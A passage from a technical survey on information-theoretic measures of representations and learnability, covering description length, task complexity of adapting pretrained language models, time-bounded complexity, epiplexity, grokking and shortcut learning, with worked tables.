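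Validation loss and description length always rank representations, even when none comes close to solving the task. Description length also grows without limit if the labels are noisy, since every further label adds to it. The two new measures avoid these problems by using the user's error tolerance as a target loss ε. Surplus description length stops growing once the loss curve stays at or below ε. If the data run out before the curve reaches ε, both new measures return a lower bound, such as "more than 60 examples", so the user knows it is too early to choose.

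If the target loss ε is lower than the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels, both measures are infinite. For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs with all the available data and using its loss as ε. In an application, the target can come from the specification. If an object detector has to be right in 80% of video frames, the best representation is the one that reaches 80% with the fewest labels.

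Donoway and colleagues do without a chosen target. They subtract the loss that the trained network actually reaches on test data:

excess description length = Σ L(i) − n · L_test.

One can compute this excess from an ordinary training run and a test set. It is at most the surplus over the best achievable loss, and the difference per example goes to zero as the network approaches that loss. But the excess is also small when a network learns little, a problem the target ε was meant to prevent.

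### How the ranking changes with the number of examples

Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on three representations of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The first was the last hidden layer of a small network trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10. The second was the raw pixels. The third came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. This one reduced each digit to eight numbers. The probe was a network with two hidden layers. In the table, losses and lengths are in nats and the target loss is 0.1.

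| Measure | CIFAR features | Raw pixels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length, 60 examples | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Validation loss, 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | More than 1,705 |
| ε-sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | More than 31,936 |

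The autoencoder features have the shortest description length with 60 examples, but with 31,936 the CIFAR features have the shortest by a wide margin. The early ranking was premature because no probe predicted well at that point. The probe on raw pixels did worse than guessing evenly among the ten digits, which encodes 60 labels in 138 nats.

Description length is also slow to reflect a change in which representation has the lower loss. At 31,936 examples, the raw pixels have a lower loss than the autoencoder features but still a slightly longer description length, because description length includes the losses from the start of training.

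Reaching the target loss of 0.1 takes about 90% fewer labels with the CIFAR features than with raw pixels. The exact factor is uncertain because Whitney and colleagues trained probes at only 20 sample sizes, each about 1.57 times the one before, and reported the first size at which the loss met the target. The loss could have reached 0.1 anywhere between about 2,170 and 3,395 examples with the CIFAR features, and between about 20,400 and 31,936 with the pixels. The pixels therefore need between 6 and 15 times as many labels.

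The second experiment used ELMo, a language model whose three layers each give a representation of every word in a sentence. The probe labeled words with their part of speech. With 461 examples, the lowest layer, layer 0, had the shortest description length, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest, at 52,649 nats against 65,469 for layer 2 and 92,403 for layer 0. Layer 1 reached a loss of 0.1 with 237,967 examples and layer 2 with 474,838, while layer 0 never reached it. Layer 1 had the lowest validation loss at both sizes, though with 461 examples its loss was only slightly lower than layer 0's, at 0.74 against 0.75.

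Setting a target loss removes the ranking's dependence on sample size but makes it depend on the target. For digits, the autoencoder features would rank first with a target of 0.75 instead of 0.1, since they need at most 60 examples and the other two representations need more. This is still an improvement, because someone who deploys a system usually knows how much error is acceptable, whereas the size of an evaluation dataset is often arbitrary. Whitney and colleagues accept that validation loss may be the right measure if the dataset will never grow, and mutual information if labels are free and unlimited.

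### The shortest program that adapts a pretrained model

One can also write actual programs and count their bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, do this for language models. In their definition, a task T consists of a probability distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at score δ, given a pretrained model with weights θ, is

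C(T_δ | θ) = min { |P| : P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }.

Unlike K(f), this measure allows errors as long as the average score reaches δ. The pretrained model corresponds to φ and the program P corresponds to g, except that P may also change the model's weights.

The hypothesis in the title comes from a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues. It holds that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. Some researchers supported it by fine-tuning models on few examples, others by changing few weights or by writing good prompts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all three as ways to write a short program:

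- **Prompts.** The program contains compressed instructions or worked examples and puts them before each question.
- **Training data.** The program contains compressed examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers anything.
- **Adaptors.** The program contains the weights of a trained adaptor.

The pretrained model itself compresses the text. A program's length is the size of its Python script plus the compressed text or weights. Python's libraries don't count toward this length.

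The researchers used three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones brought no substantial further gain. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with reference translations. The best scores on following instructions, such as "use only lowercase", required programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

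Prompts mostly gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training data at medium lengths and adaptors at the longest. The script alone takes 3,704 bits in the programs that use prompts. If the 4,358-bit program is one of these, its prompt takes only about 650 bits.

Some other ways of adapting a model produced much longer programs. Storing one bit for each changed weight of SmolLM3 would take 3 billion bits, while the full set of maths training examples takes about 30 million. Training only the model's output layer, which is similar to linear probing, gave neither short programs nor high scores. A linear probe can therefore badly underestimate what a short program could do with the same model.

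Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With a randomly initialised version of the smaller Olmo3, no program scored above 1.1% on the maths problems. With the pretrained version, the best score was 67.6%, which required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, increasing program length beyond about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. The researchers see this as support for the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, they acknowledge that part of the effect may be due to the post-training data, which included maths problems from or based on the GSM8K training set and instructions like those in the test. In that case, θ already contains some of the solution, much like a φ that contains the answer.

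These lengths are upper bounds, and they do not measure how many bits the pretrained model saves. Measuring that would also require the length of the shortest program without θ, which nobody knows how to estimate. By the same argument as for φ and g, the saving is at most about K(θ). For the larger Olmo3, stored at 16 bits per weight, the saving could be anything up to about 512 billion bits.

The length of an actual program, unlike an area, can serve as L in the Occam bound if θ does not depend on the examples. With 10,000 independent examples, the added term for 4,358 bits is 0.39. If someone fixes the script in advance and only a 650-bit prompt depends on the data, the term falls to 0.15.

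Task complexity also avoids the circularity, because it does not involve a learning curve. But it does not measure how hard the program is to find. The adaptors for the maths problems came from training on 395,000 examples, none of which count towards the program's length. A learner may therefore still need many examples to find a short adaptation program. To test the third link, someone would have to record how many labelled examples each search needed and compare that number with the length of the program.

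### What each measure depends on

Each of these measures depends on more than the representation and the task. The table lists what else the user has to choose.

| Measure | What the user has to fix |
|---|---|
| Validation loss | Probe, training method, number of examples |
| Mutual information | Nothing in theory; in practice, the probe and its training method |
| Description length | Probe, training method, number and order of examples |
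| Surplus description length | Probe, training method, target loss |
| ε-sample complexity | Probe, training method, target loss |
| Excess description length | Probe, training method, number and order of examples |
| Task complexity given a pretrained model | Target score, programming language and its free libraries; in practice, also the methods of searching for programs |

The training method includes the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Donoway and colleagues note that a higher learning rate can lower the final loss but make early predictions worse, which lengthens the message. They regard this dependence on the training method as useful because methods differ in how much they extract from the same data, but comparisons of representations must hold the method fixed. For language models, the choice of which part of the response counts as the label also matters. A model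 quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", and the bits for learning this phrase do not measure its ability to find the answer, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* combines several probes to reduce the dependence on any single one. Li and colleagues train probes with zero to seven hidden layers in parallel. They encode each label with a mixture of the probes' predictions, giving more weight to probes that have predicted well so far. The probe with the most weight can change as the data grow. Complex probes need no separate penalty, because they predict badly when they have seen few examples, which lengthens the message.

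Li and colleagues compared six pretrained image networks on 19 datasets. A network trained on labelled images came third with linear probes, fifth with deeper probes and sixth by the combined description length. The researchers take such changes as evidence that the choice of probe affects which representation ranks highest, but the evidence is weak. By their own test, two networks differ significantly only if their average ranks are at least 1.89 apart, and the four lowest-ranked networks were never more than 1.4 apart. The top two were the same under all three methods.

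Learning curves for single datasets give clearer evidence. On PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on pretrained features after about 150,000 examples, but deeper probes on the same features still outperformed training from scratch. Someone who tested only the linear probe would have concluded that the representation was no longer worth using.

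## Running time and what a learner can find

A short program helps a learner only if the learner can find it and run it in a reasonable time. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how hard the program is to find or how long it takes to run, as encryption shows.

Encrypting every photograph with the same secret 256-bit key lengthens a program that recognises dogs by at most the length of the key and a decryption routine. The mutual information between input and label does not change, because encryption is reversible. For a learner that knows the cipher, the sample-size formula with ε = 0.05 adds only about 3,550 examples for the 256 bits.

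The obstacle is finding the key. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all, and nobody has published a much faster attack on a good cipher. The hidden parity task has a similar program, a fixed loop plus 100 secret bits, but Gaussian elimination finds those bits almost at once, and program length doesn't reflect this difference.

Parity also becomes hard for a learner with too little memory. For 100 positions, Gaussian elimination stores about 100 equations of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites Ran Raz's 2018 theorem that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of positions needs exponentially many examples.

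Cryptographers make the encryption example precise with pseudorandom functions. Such a function takes a secret key and an input and returns a bit. Without the key, no efficient program can tell it from a function whose values come from coin tosses, even if the program can choose the inputs at which it sees the function's values. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) shows that no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance. If one could, it could be used to tell the two kinds of function apart. After training on some of a function's values, it would predict the value at a new input correctly half the time if the values came from coin tosses, and more often if the function were pseudorandom.

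Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, some functions have programs only slightly longer than their key and are still impossible to learn in practice.

### Adding running time to program length

The simplest repair is to set a time limit. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x given y is

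K^t(x | y) = min { |p| : p outputs x from y within t steps }.

Leonid Levin proposed a version without a fixed time limit, which minimises |p| + log₂ t. Doubling the running time adds as much to this total as one more bit of program. Searching through all 2^256 keys adds at least 256, which is no less than writing the key into the program would add.

A time limit matters most when φ is easy to compute but hard to undo. Suppose the input is a pair of 500-digit primes, and the task is to say whether the second-to-last binary digit of the smaller one is 1. On the raw input, g only has to read off the digit. If φ replaces the two primes with their product, the product still determines the answer, and a short program can recover the primes by trying every possible divisor, so K(g) rises by only a constant. But no published method can factor such a product in any practical time, so as far as anyone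 knows, g would need to be much longer to meet a time limit.

However, the time limit does not solve the encryption example, because K^t excludes programs that are slow to run but not programs that are hard to find. Decryption is fast with the key, so the shortest fast program is still only about 256 bits longer than it was before encryption.

Without a time limit, describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y, up to a small term. Goldberg and colleagues note that this fails in general when running time is limited. If the two primes are described first, their product adds almost nothing to the description, because multiplication is fast. If the product is described first, a fast program may have to store a good part of one prime, even though the product already determines it.

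Time-bounded complexity is computable, because one can run every candidate program for t steps and keep the shortest one that outputs the data. This search takes exponential time, and there is no efficient method if one-way functions exist.

### From compressors to learners

An efficient method for estimating K^t would make a very powerful learner possible. Several theorems in meta-complexity, the study of how hard such complexities are to compute, establish versions of this result.

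Take 1,000 examples of the hidden parity. Given the inputs, the labels take about 100 bits to describe, whereas labels from coin tosses would take about 1,000. An efficient estimator of complexity could therefore tell the two kinds of dataset apart. To get from there to predictions, theorists use an argument by Andrew Yao:

1. Start with a dataset in which all 1,000 labels are coin tosses, and replace them by the true labels one at a time.
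2. The estimator's verdict changes from "random" to "structured" by the end, so one replacement changes the probability of each verdict by about 1/1,000 on average.
3. To predict an unknown label, put a random guess in its place and keep or reverse the guess according to the verdict. This is right about 50.1% of the time.
4. Combine many such weak predictors into an accurate one by boosting, a standard technique in machine learning.

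The strongest result in the survey assumes there is an efficient randomised algorithm whose estimate for any n-bit string lies between K and K^t + O(log n). Given such an algorithm, an efficient learner can predict the next block of any sequence that comes from a random source with an s-bit program and a known time limit. Its predictions are close to the true probabilities at most positions, and the number of blocks it needs is proportional to s, up to logarithmic factors.

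The learner is a fast version of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to continuations that make the whole sequence easier to describe. Without a time limit, Solomonoff's method needs about s/(ε²δ) blocks, where ε is the allowed error of a prediction and δ is the share of positions where the error may exceed ε. The known bound for the fast version grows much more steeply, with 1/(ε⁶δ⁵) and the square of the block length. It is an open problem whether an efficient learner could need as few blocks as Solomonoff's method.

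One can turn such a sequence predictor into an efficient learner for every function that a small circuit computes, as long as an efficient program can generate the examples. Even with noisy labels, the learner does almost as well as the best small circuit.

This learner would also break every pseudorandom function, so its starting assumption is false if cryptography is secure. The assumption would hold if every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, were easy on typical inputs. The theorems therefore do not supply a usable general-purpose learner, but they do show that, for unrestricted circuits, learning is about as hard as recognising that data have a short, fast description.

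In some settings, the link is an exact equivalence. With uniformly random inputs, an efficient learner for a class of circuits exists if and only if an efficient test can distinguish labels produced by circuits in the class from coin tosses. Yao's argument turns a test into a learner. In the other direction, the test trains the learner on all the examples but the last and checks whether it predicts the last label.

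Some more restricted classes can be learned without any unproven assumption. In 2016 Marco Carmosino and colleagues found a learner for fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo a prime. They started from an efficient test that rejects the full truth table of any small circuit of this type but accepts most other tables. The learner's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but the inputs must be uniformly random and the learner must be able to query the labels of inputs it chooses. Nobody knows another way to learn this class, or whether random examples would be enough to learn it reasonably fast.

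### Information that a limited predictor can use

Mutual information has a similar repair. In 2020 Xu and colleagues replaced the ideal predictor in Shannon's definition with the best one from a chosen family V, such as linear classifiers or networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains about the label is then

H_V(Y | X) = min over p in V of E[ −log₂ p(Y | X) ],

where E is the average over examples. Predictive V-information is the amount by which seeing the input lowers this uncertainty. Processing cannot increase mutual information, but it can increase V-information, for instance when a change to polar coordinates lets a linear classifier separate a disc from the ring around it.

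V-information therefore detects many changes of representation that K and mutual information miss. But it depends on the choice of V, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that limiting V to fast predictors doesn't account for the time it takes to find one. If V contains every program that runs in under a second, it contains the program with the secret key built in, so encrypting the photographs barely changes V-information. V-information also measures only how well the best predictor does, not how much structure that predictor contains.

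### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes two quantities, one for the structure in the data and one for the part that looks random to an observer with limited computing time. Let X be random data, and let P be a program that can generate data and compute the probability of any outcome within T steps. Choose the program with the smallest expected two-part description length:

P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[ −log₂ P(X) ].

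The first term, |P*|, is the epiplexity of X, the structure the observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy of X. For a prediction task, P assigns probabilities to labels given inputs. The formula resembles Achille and colleagues' measure of a dataset, but adds a time limit on the program and an average over the source.

We have to choose P before drawing the data, which matters when the data contain a secret. Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The table compares the generator's output with a million coin tosses, ignoring constants and small terms.

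| Measure, in bits | Coin tosses | Generator output |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,000,000 | 256 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | 1,000,000 | 256 |
| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | 1,000,000 | 256 |
| Time-bounded entropy | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | 0 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov complexities are low because one chooses the program after seeing the string, so it can contain the seed. A program that has to work for every seed can't have the right one built in. The paper proves that if the generator is secure, no such program can do much better than by treating the output as coin tosses.

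If each set of photographs is encrypted with its own random key, a time-limited predictor can learn almost nothing from them. If every set uses the same key, the definition still allows a program that contains the key, and epiplexity rises by only about 256 bits.

The estimation method closes this gap because it is limited to programs that train a neural network and then apply it. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to M tokens takes about 2NM. The researchers look for the combination of network size and training data that gives the shortest total description within a budget of T operations. They estimate the network's description length with requential coding or from the area under its learning curve. Since training counts towards the budget, a key that training cannot find doesn't help, even if it never changes.

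One experiment shows how hidden information can increase the computation a learner needs. A network saw random rows of 32 cells with the first h cells hidden, and had to predict what each full row would become after four updates by a fixed rule, rule 30. The program that generates the data is equally short for every h. The network eventually reached the best possible loss, h bits, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if it tried all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells.

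Another experiment shows that a learner with less computing time may need a longer program. Two networks had to predict the result of many updates by rule 54, one directly and the other by working through the intermediate rows. With small budgets, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because it learned more of the patterns the rule produces. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. That network had probably found the short program, which applies the rule repeatedly. The researchers expect such drops to be rare in natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

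The order of the data can also matter. The researchers trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. A short program converts either format into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexities are almost equal. However, it is easy to compute the position from the moves but hard to recover the moves from the position. With enough computation, putting the position first gave both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from this order judged which side was ahead more accurately than the others, although they were no better at chess puzzles.

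For equal amounts of data and computation, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail. The researchers suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it carries over to so many other tasks. The ranking fits that explanation, but text, chess and photographs differ in many other ways.

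Whether high epiplexity is desirable depends on which program it describes. Data for pretraining φ should have high epiplexity, so that the network absorbs a lot of structure that later tasks can reuse. Once φ is trained, the labels should have low epiplexity given φ(x), so that little is left for g to learn, and low time-bounded entropy as well. The paper stresses that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is relevant to any particular task.

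Assuming that one-way functions exist, the researchers prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data, and therefore without limit. They acknowledge that this lower bound is far below their experimental estimates for natural data. The proof also does not identify any example of data whose epiplexity grows this way.

### Does training find short programs?

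Ordinary training may produce a longer program even when the learner could find a short one. Grokking, in which a network becomes accurate on new examples long after it has fit its training examples, offered an early way to study this. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks learning arithmetic could fit all their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, become accurate on new ones.

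*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* tracked the description length of such networks during training. The tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible equations as training data. To measure a network, the researchers simplified its weight matrices and rounded the numbers in them as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2, a standard compressor. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by compressing the weights directly.

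The networks' description length rose while they memorised the training equations and fell as they began to generalise. In an example from the researchers' summary of *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, a network fitted the training data within a few hundred steps but generalised only after around 100,000. Regularisation is a penalty or other constraint that discourages complicated solutions. Networks trained without it memorised the equations but never generalised, and their description length stayed high.

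This pattern fits the idea that generalisation comes with a shorter program, but it does not show that the shorter program causes generalisation. Regularisation can both make weights easier to compress and help a network generalise, and only the regularised networks showed both effects. The pattern also depends on how it is measured. With rounding alone, the estimates were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks with weight decay, the most common form of regularisation.

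The final descriptions were still too long to guarantee anything about new equations, so every bound in the paper was vacuous. Training on 20% of the equations gives about 2,550 examples. For a network that makes no mistakes on them, the Occam bound on the error rate falls below 1 only if the network's description is shorter than about 7,400 bits, which is under one kilobyte.

The researchers also proposed a regulariser that favours simpler weight matrices. It produced the most compressible networks in their experiments, and these networks generalised. But in 2025, Shaw and colleagues wrote that work on compressing networks, including this study, had not yet led to regularisers that reliably improve generalisation.

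Shaw and colleagues proved that some description-length objectives for training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a guarantee like that of Kolmogorov complexity. As the network's size limits grow, the smallest value of such an objective comes within a constant of the length of the shortest two-part description of any dataset, and the constant is the same for every dataset.

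The proof builds a transformer whose weights act as an interpreter for a universal machine. Learned tokens in front of the input hold the program. Longer programs need more tokens, and longer running times need more layers, but the layers can share weights. A program of |z| bits then adds only |z| bits to the description, plus a constant for the interpreter. If the ordinary weight matrices hold the program instead, the known bound grows with the square of |z|.

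Shaw and colleagues acknowledge two practical weaknesses in this guarantee. It holds only as the network's limits grow, and the constant may be large compared with what a real dataset requires. It also applies only to the minimum of the objective, which training may never reach.

To test this, the researchers built an objective that standard optimisers can work with. Under this objective, weights take few bits if they cluster around a few shared values. The task was to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and the test strings were longer than the training strings. The researchers knew that a short description existed because they had built a simple solution by hand, using a tool that translates programs into transformer weights.

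| Starting weights | Objective | Description of the network, in bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective favours the hand-built network, whose description is about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random weights failed to find anything like it. The failure was therefore in the search. This result covers only one task and one form of the objective, and a better optimiser might succeed.

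The same thing happened with a much smaller network that only had to copy its input. In the hand-built solution, the weights clustered tightly around several values. During training from random weights, these clusters merged into a single broad one, so each weight took more bits to describe. Shaw and colleagues suspect this merging is one reason for the failure, and suggest looking for optimisers that prevent it or for different objectives.

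Bounds on test error depend on the description that training finds. With 10,000 independent examples, the PAC-Bayes bound adds about 0.17 to the training error for a network that takes 870 bits to describe. The bound is vacuous for a network that takes 2.8 million bits, even though a much shorter solution exists.

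## Robustness when the data change

According to the last link of the chain, a predictor with a short program should keep working when conditions change. Whether it does depends on what changes, because researchers use "robust" for at least three properties:

- **Robustness to noisy labels.** Some training labels are wrong, but the predictor still learns the right rule.
- **Robustness to a new source.** The predictor stays accurate when new examples come from a different source than the training examples, such as another variety of mango.
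- **Robustness to perturbed inputs.** The predictor still gives the right answer when someone who knows how it works makes small changes to an input to cause a mistake.

### What the Occam bound covers

If noise flips a random 10% of the labels in the hidden parity task, the training sample and new noisy examples still come from the same source, so the Occam bound applies. The correct 100-bit program disagrees with about 10% of the training labels. With 10,000 training examples, the bound on its disagreement with new noisy labels is 16%. A program that gets the true label wrong with probability e disagrees with the noisy label with probability 0.1 + 0.8e, so the 16% bound implies that the 100-bit program's error on the true labels is at most 7.5%.

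This protection requires the noise to be random. If annotators mislabel every grainy photograph of a dog, adding the short rule "no dog if the photograph is grainy" makes the program fit the labels better. The bound then guarantees agreement with the annotators' labels rather than the correct ones.

The Occam bound alone guarantees nothing about the error on data from a new source. The error can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose the colour of an object matches its label in 95% of the training examples but in only 5% of the new ones. The distance is 0.9, and the error of a very short program that predicts the label from the colour rises from 5% to 95%. More training examples would tighten the Occam bound without changing the distance or these error rates. *Understanding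 the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a bound for language models that reason in steps, which also needs an extra term for each step whose data come from a shifted source.

The adversarial error measures how a program handles perturbed inputs. It is the probability that some permitted change to a new input leads to a wrong answer, and it can be high even when the ordinary error is low. Researchers could measure the adversarial error on the training examples and use it in the Occam bound, since the proof only requires that each example count as right or wrong. But that would not tell them whether any short program has a low adversarial error.

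### The preferred feature depends on the sample size

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. For example, most photographs of water birds show water, so a network can classify many of them by the background. A network that relies on this shortcut misclassifies a duck in a field.

Marty and colleagues explain when a learner will use a shortcut. They assume that the training data come from a mixture of environments and that the mixture changes later. They model the learner as minimising the expected two-part description length of N labels,

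L(p) + N · (H + D(p)),

where L(p) is the length of the predictor p in bits and H is the conditional entropy of the labels. D(p) is the number of excess bits per label that p needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. H is the same for every predictor, so the learner chooses the p with the smallest L(p) + N · D(p).

The message includes the predictor only once, but it includes the excess bits for every label. Short predictors therefore win when there are few examples, and accurate ones win when there are many. Suppose a learner can choose among three features:

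- A shortcut takes 200 bits and leaves 0.3 excess bits per label.
- A robust feature takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1.
- A complex feature that is specific to the training source takes 20,000 bits and leaves none.

The table gives the total for each, with the smallest in bold.

| Examples | Shortcut | Robust feature | Source-specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **500** | 2,100 | 20,000 |
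| 9,000 | **2,900** | **2,900** | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | **7,000** | 20,000 |
| 180,000 | 54,200 | **20,000** | **20,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 102,000 | **20,000** |

The learner switches to a longer predictor once the bits it saves on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. The robust feature takes 1,800 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.2 bits per label, so the learner switches to it after 9,000 examples. The source-specific feature takes another 18,000 bits and saves another 0.1 bits per label, so the learner switches to it after 180,000.

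More data therefore improves robustness at the lower threshold and reduces it at the upper one. A source-specific feature could be a camera artefact that shows which collection a photograph comes from, and therefore how much to trust the background. The artefact improves predictions on the training mixture but may be useless for photographs from a new camera.

The learner may also never choose the robust feature, whatever the sample size. If the source-specific feature took only 2,500 bits, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to that feature at about 7,700 examples.

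### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks switch features in this way. The task was to classify handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5, and the shape of the digit was the robust feature. The researchers also coloured the digits, using green for label 0 and red for label 1 in one environment and the reverse in the other.

In one setting, 75% of the images came from one environment and 25% from the other. Colour alone therefore predicted the label correctly in 75% of cases, leaving 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while shape predicted it perfectly.

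In the other setting, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, which limited predictions from shape alone to at most 85% accuracy, with a loss of at least 0.61 bits per label. They also replaced the rightmost column of pixels with a watermark, using 50 random patterns for each environment. A network that has memorised all 100 patterns can identify the environment from the watermark and then infer the label from the colour, even when the label was flipped.

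The researchers used prequential coding to estimate the length of a predictor for each feature, training networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They used these lengths and the losses on test data to calculate where the switches should occur. They then trained new networks on the unshuffled data at many sample sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how far accuracy fell.

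In the first setting, the networks relied on colour when the sample was small and on shape when it was large. In the second, they relied on shape at intermediate sample sizes and on the watermark at larger ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks. The correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, and the predicted points were close to the observed ones.

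The theory's main limitation is that each candidate predictor uses a separate feature, so it predicts abrupt switches, whereas the networks switched gradually and probably combined features in between. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in real tasks often only partly predict the label, interact and cannot be neatly separated. Their networks were also small, with two hidden layers, because the length estimates require training many networks from scratch.

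The lengths come from learning curves, so the experiment does not show that program length in a fixed language would predict the switches equally well.

Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can protect against source-specific features. This follows from the theory, but applying it requires knowing roughly where the upper threshold lies, and so which features will fail later.

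### Shortcuts that more data does not remove

If a shortcut and a robust feature predict the training labels equally well, encoding the labels takes the same number of bits with either one. A learner that minimises description length therefore keeps whichever feature has the shorter description, however many examples it sees.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined each handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car and each handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks learned to classify the joined images perfectly, but relied only on the digit. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their predictions, although one network could reach 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

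In a synthetic dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient by itself, a network again relied only on the simple one. Neither combining several networks nor training them on perturbed inputs solved the problem. Shah and colleagues suggested that shortcuts in real data are usually simple, which would explain why accurate networks often fail on new sources. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined this bias rigorously and showed that networks with one hidden layer have it.

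Some networks in the 2020 experiments also relied on a simple feature that was less accurate than the complex ones, even though they had enough data to learn the complex ones separately. Under the theory, this can happen only below the switching point, so either that point was far above the sample size or these networks did not minimise description length.

A shortcut is removed by data in which it fails. For example, photographs of ducks in fields add to the excess bits that the background leaves. In the worked example, raising the shortcut's excess from 0.3 to 0.7 bits per label would lower the first threshold from 9,000 examples to 3,000.

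### How a representation moves the thresholds

A representation φ changes how many bits each feature takes, but if φ keeps all the information in the input, the excess bits per label stay the same. The table shows how some changes to the three lengths in the worked example affect the outcome.

| Effect of φ | Shortcut, bits | Robust feature, bits | Source-specific feature, bits | Sample sizes at which the robust feature wins |
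|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 9,000 to 180,000 |
| Robust feature shorter | 200 | 300 | 20,000 | 500 to 197,000 |
| Shortcut longer | 1,500 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 to 180,000 |
| All features ten times shorter | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 900 to 18,000 |
| Source-specific feature shorter | 200 | 2,000 | 2,500 | None |

When φ shortens all three features tenfold, every downstream program becomes shorter, but a learner with 50,000 examples switches from the robust feature to the source-specific one. Shortening the downstream program can therefore reduce robustness. Robustness depends on how much φ shortens the robust feature compared with the other features.

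A φ that discards the shortcut, for example by removing the colour from the digits, is even more effective, but its designer has to know in advance that colour is the shortcut.

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data has the effect in the second row. The pretrained model has already learned some of the structure that the robust feature depends on, so fewer bits remain to be learned, and the learner can adopt the feature with a smaller sample. They did not test this, because all their networks started from random weights. Pretraining may also shorten the description of the shortcut or the source-specific feature, in which case the thresholds could move either way.

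Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, had already tested a related prediction. They started from a puzzle about the language model BERT. After training on pairs of sentences, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut was right for 90% of the training pairs with overlapping words. Yet a probe could recover who did what to whom from BERT's features with over 90% accuracy, so the representation contained a robust feature that the predictor did not use.

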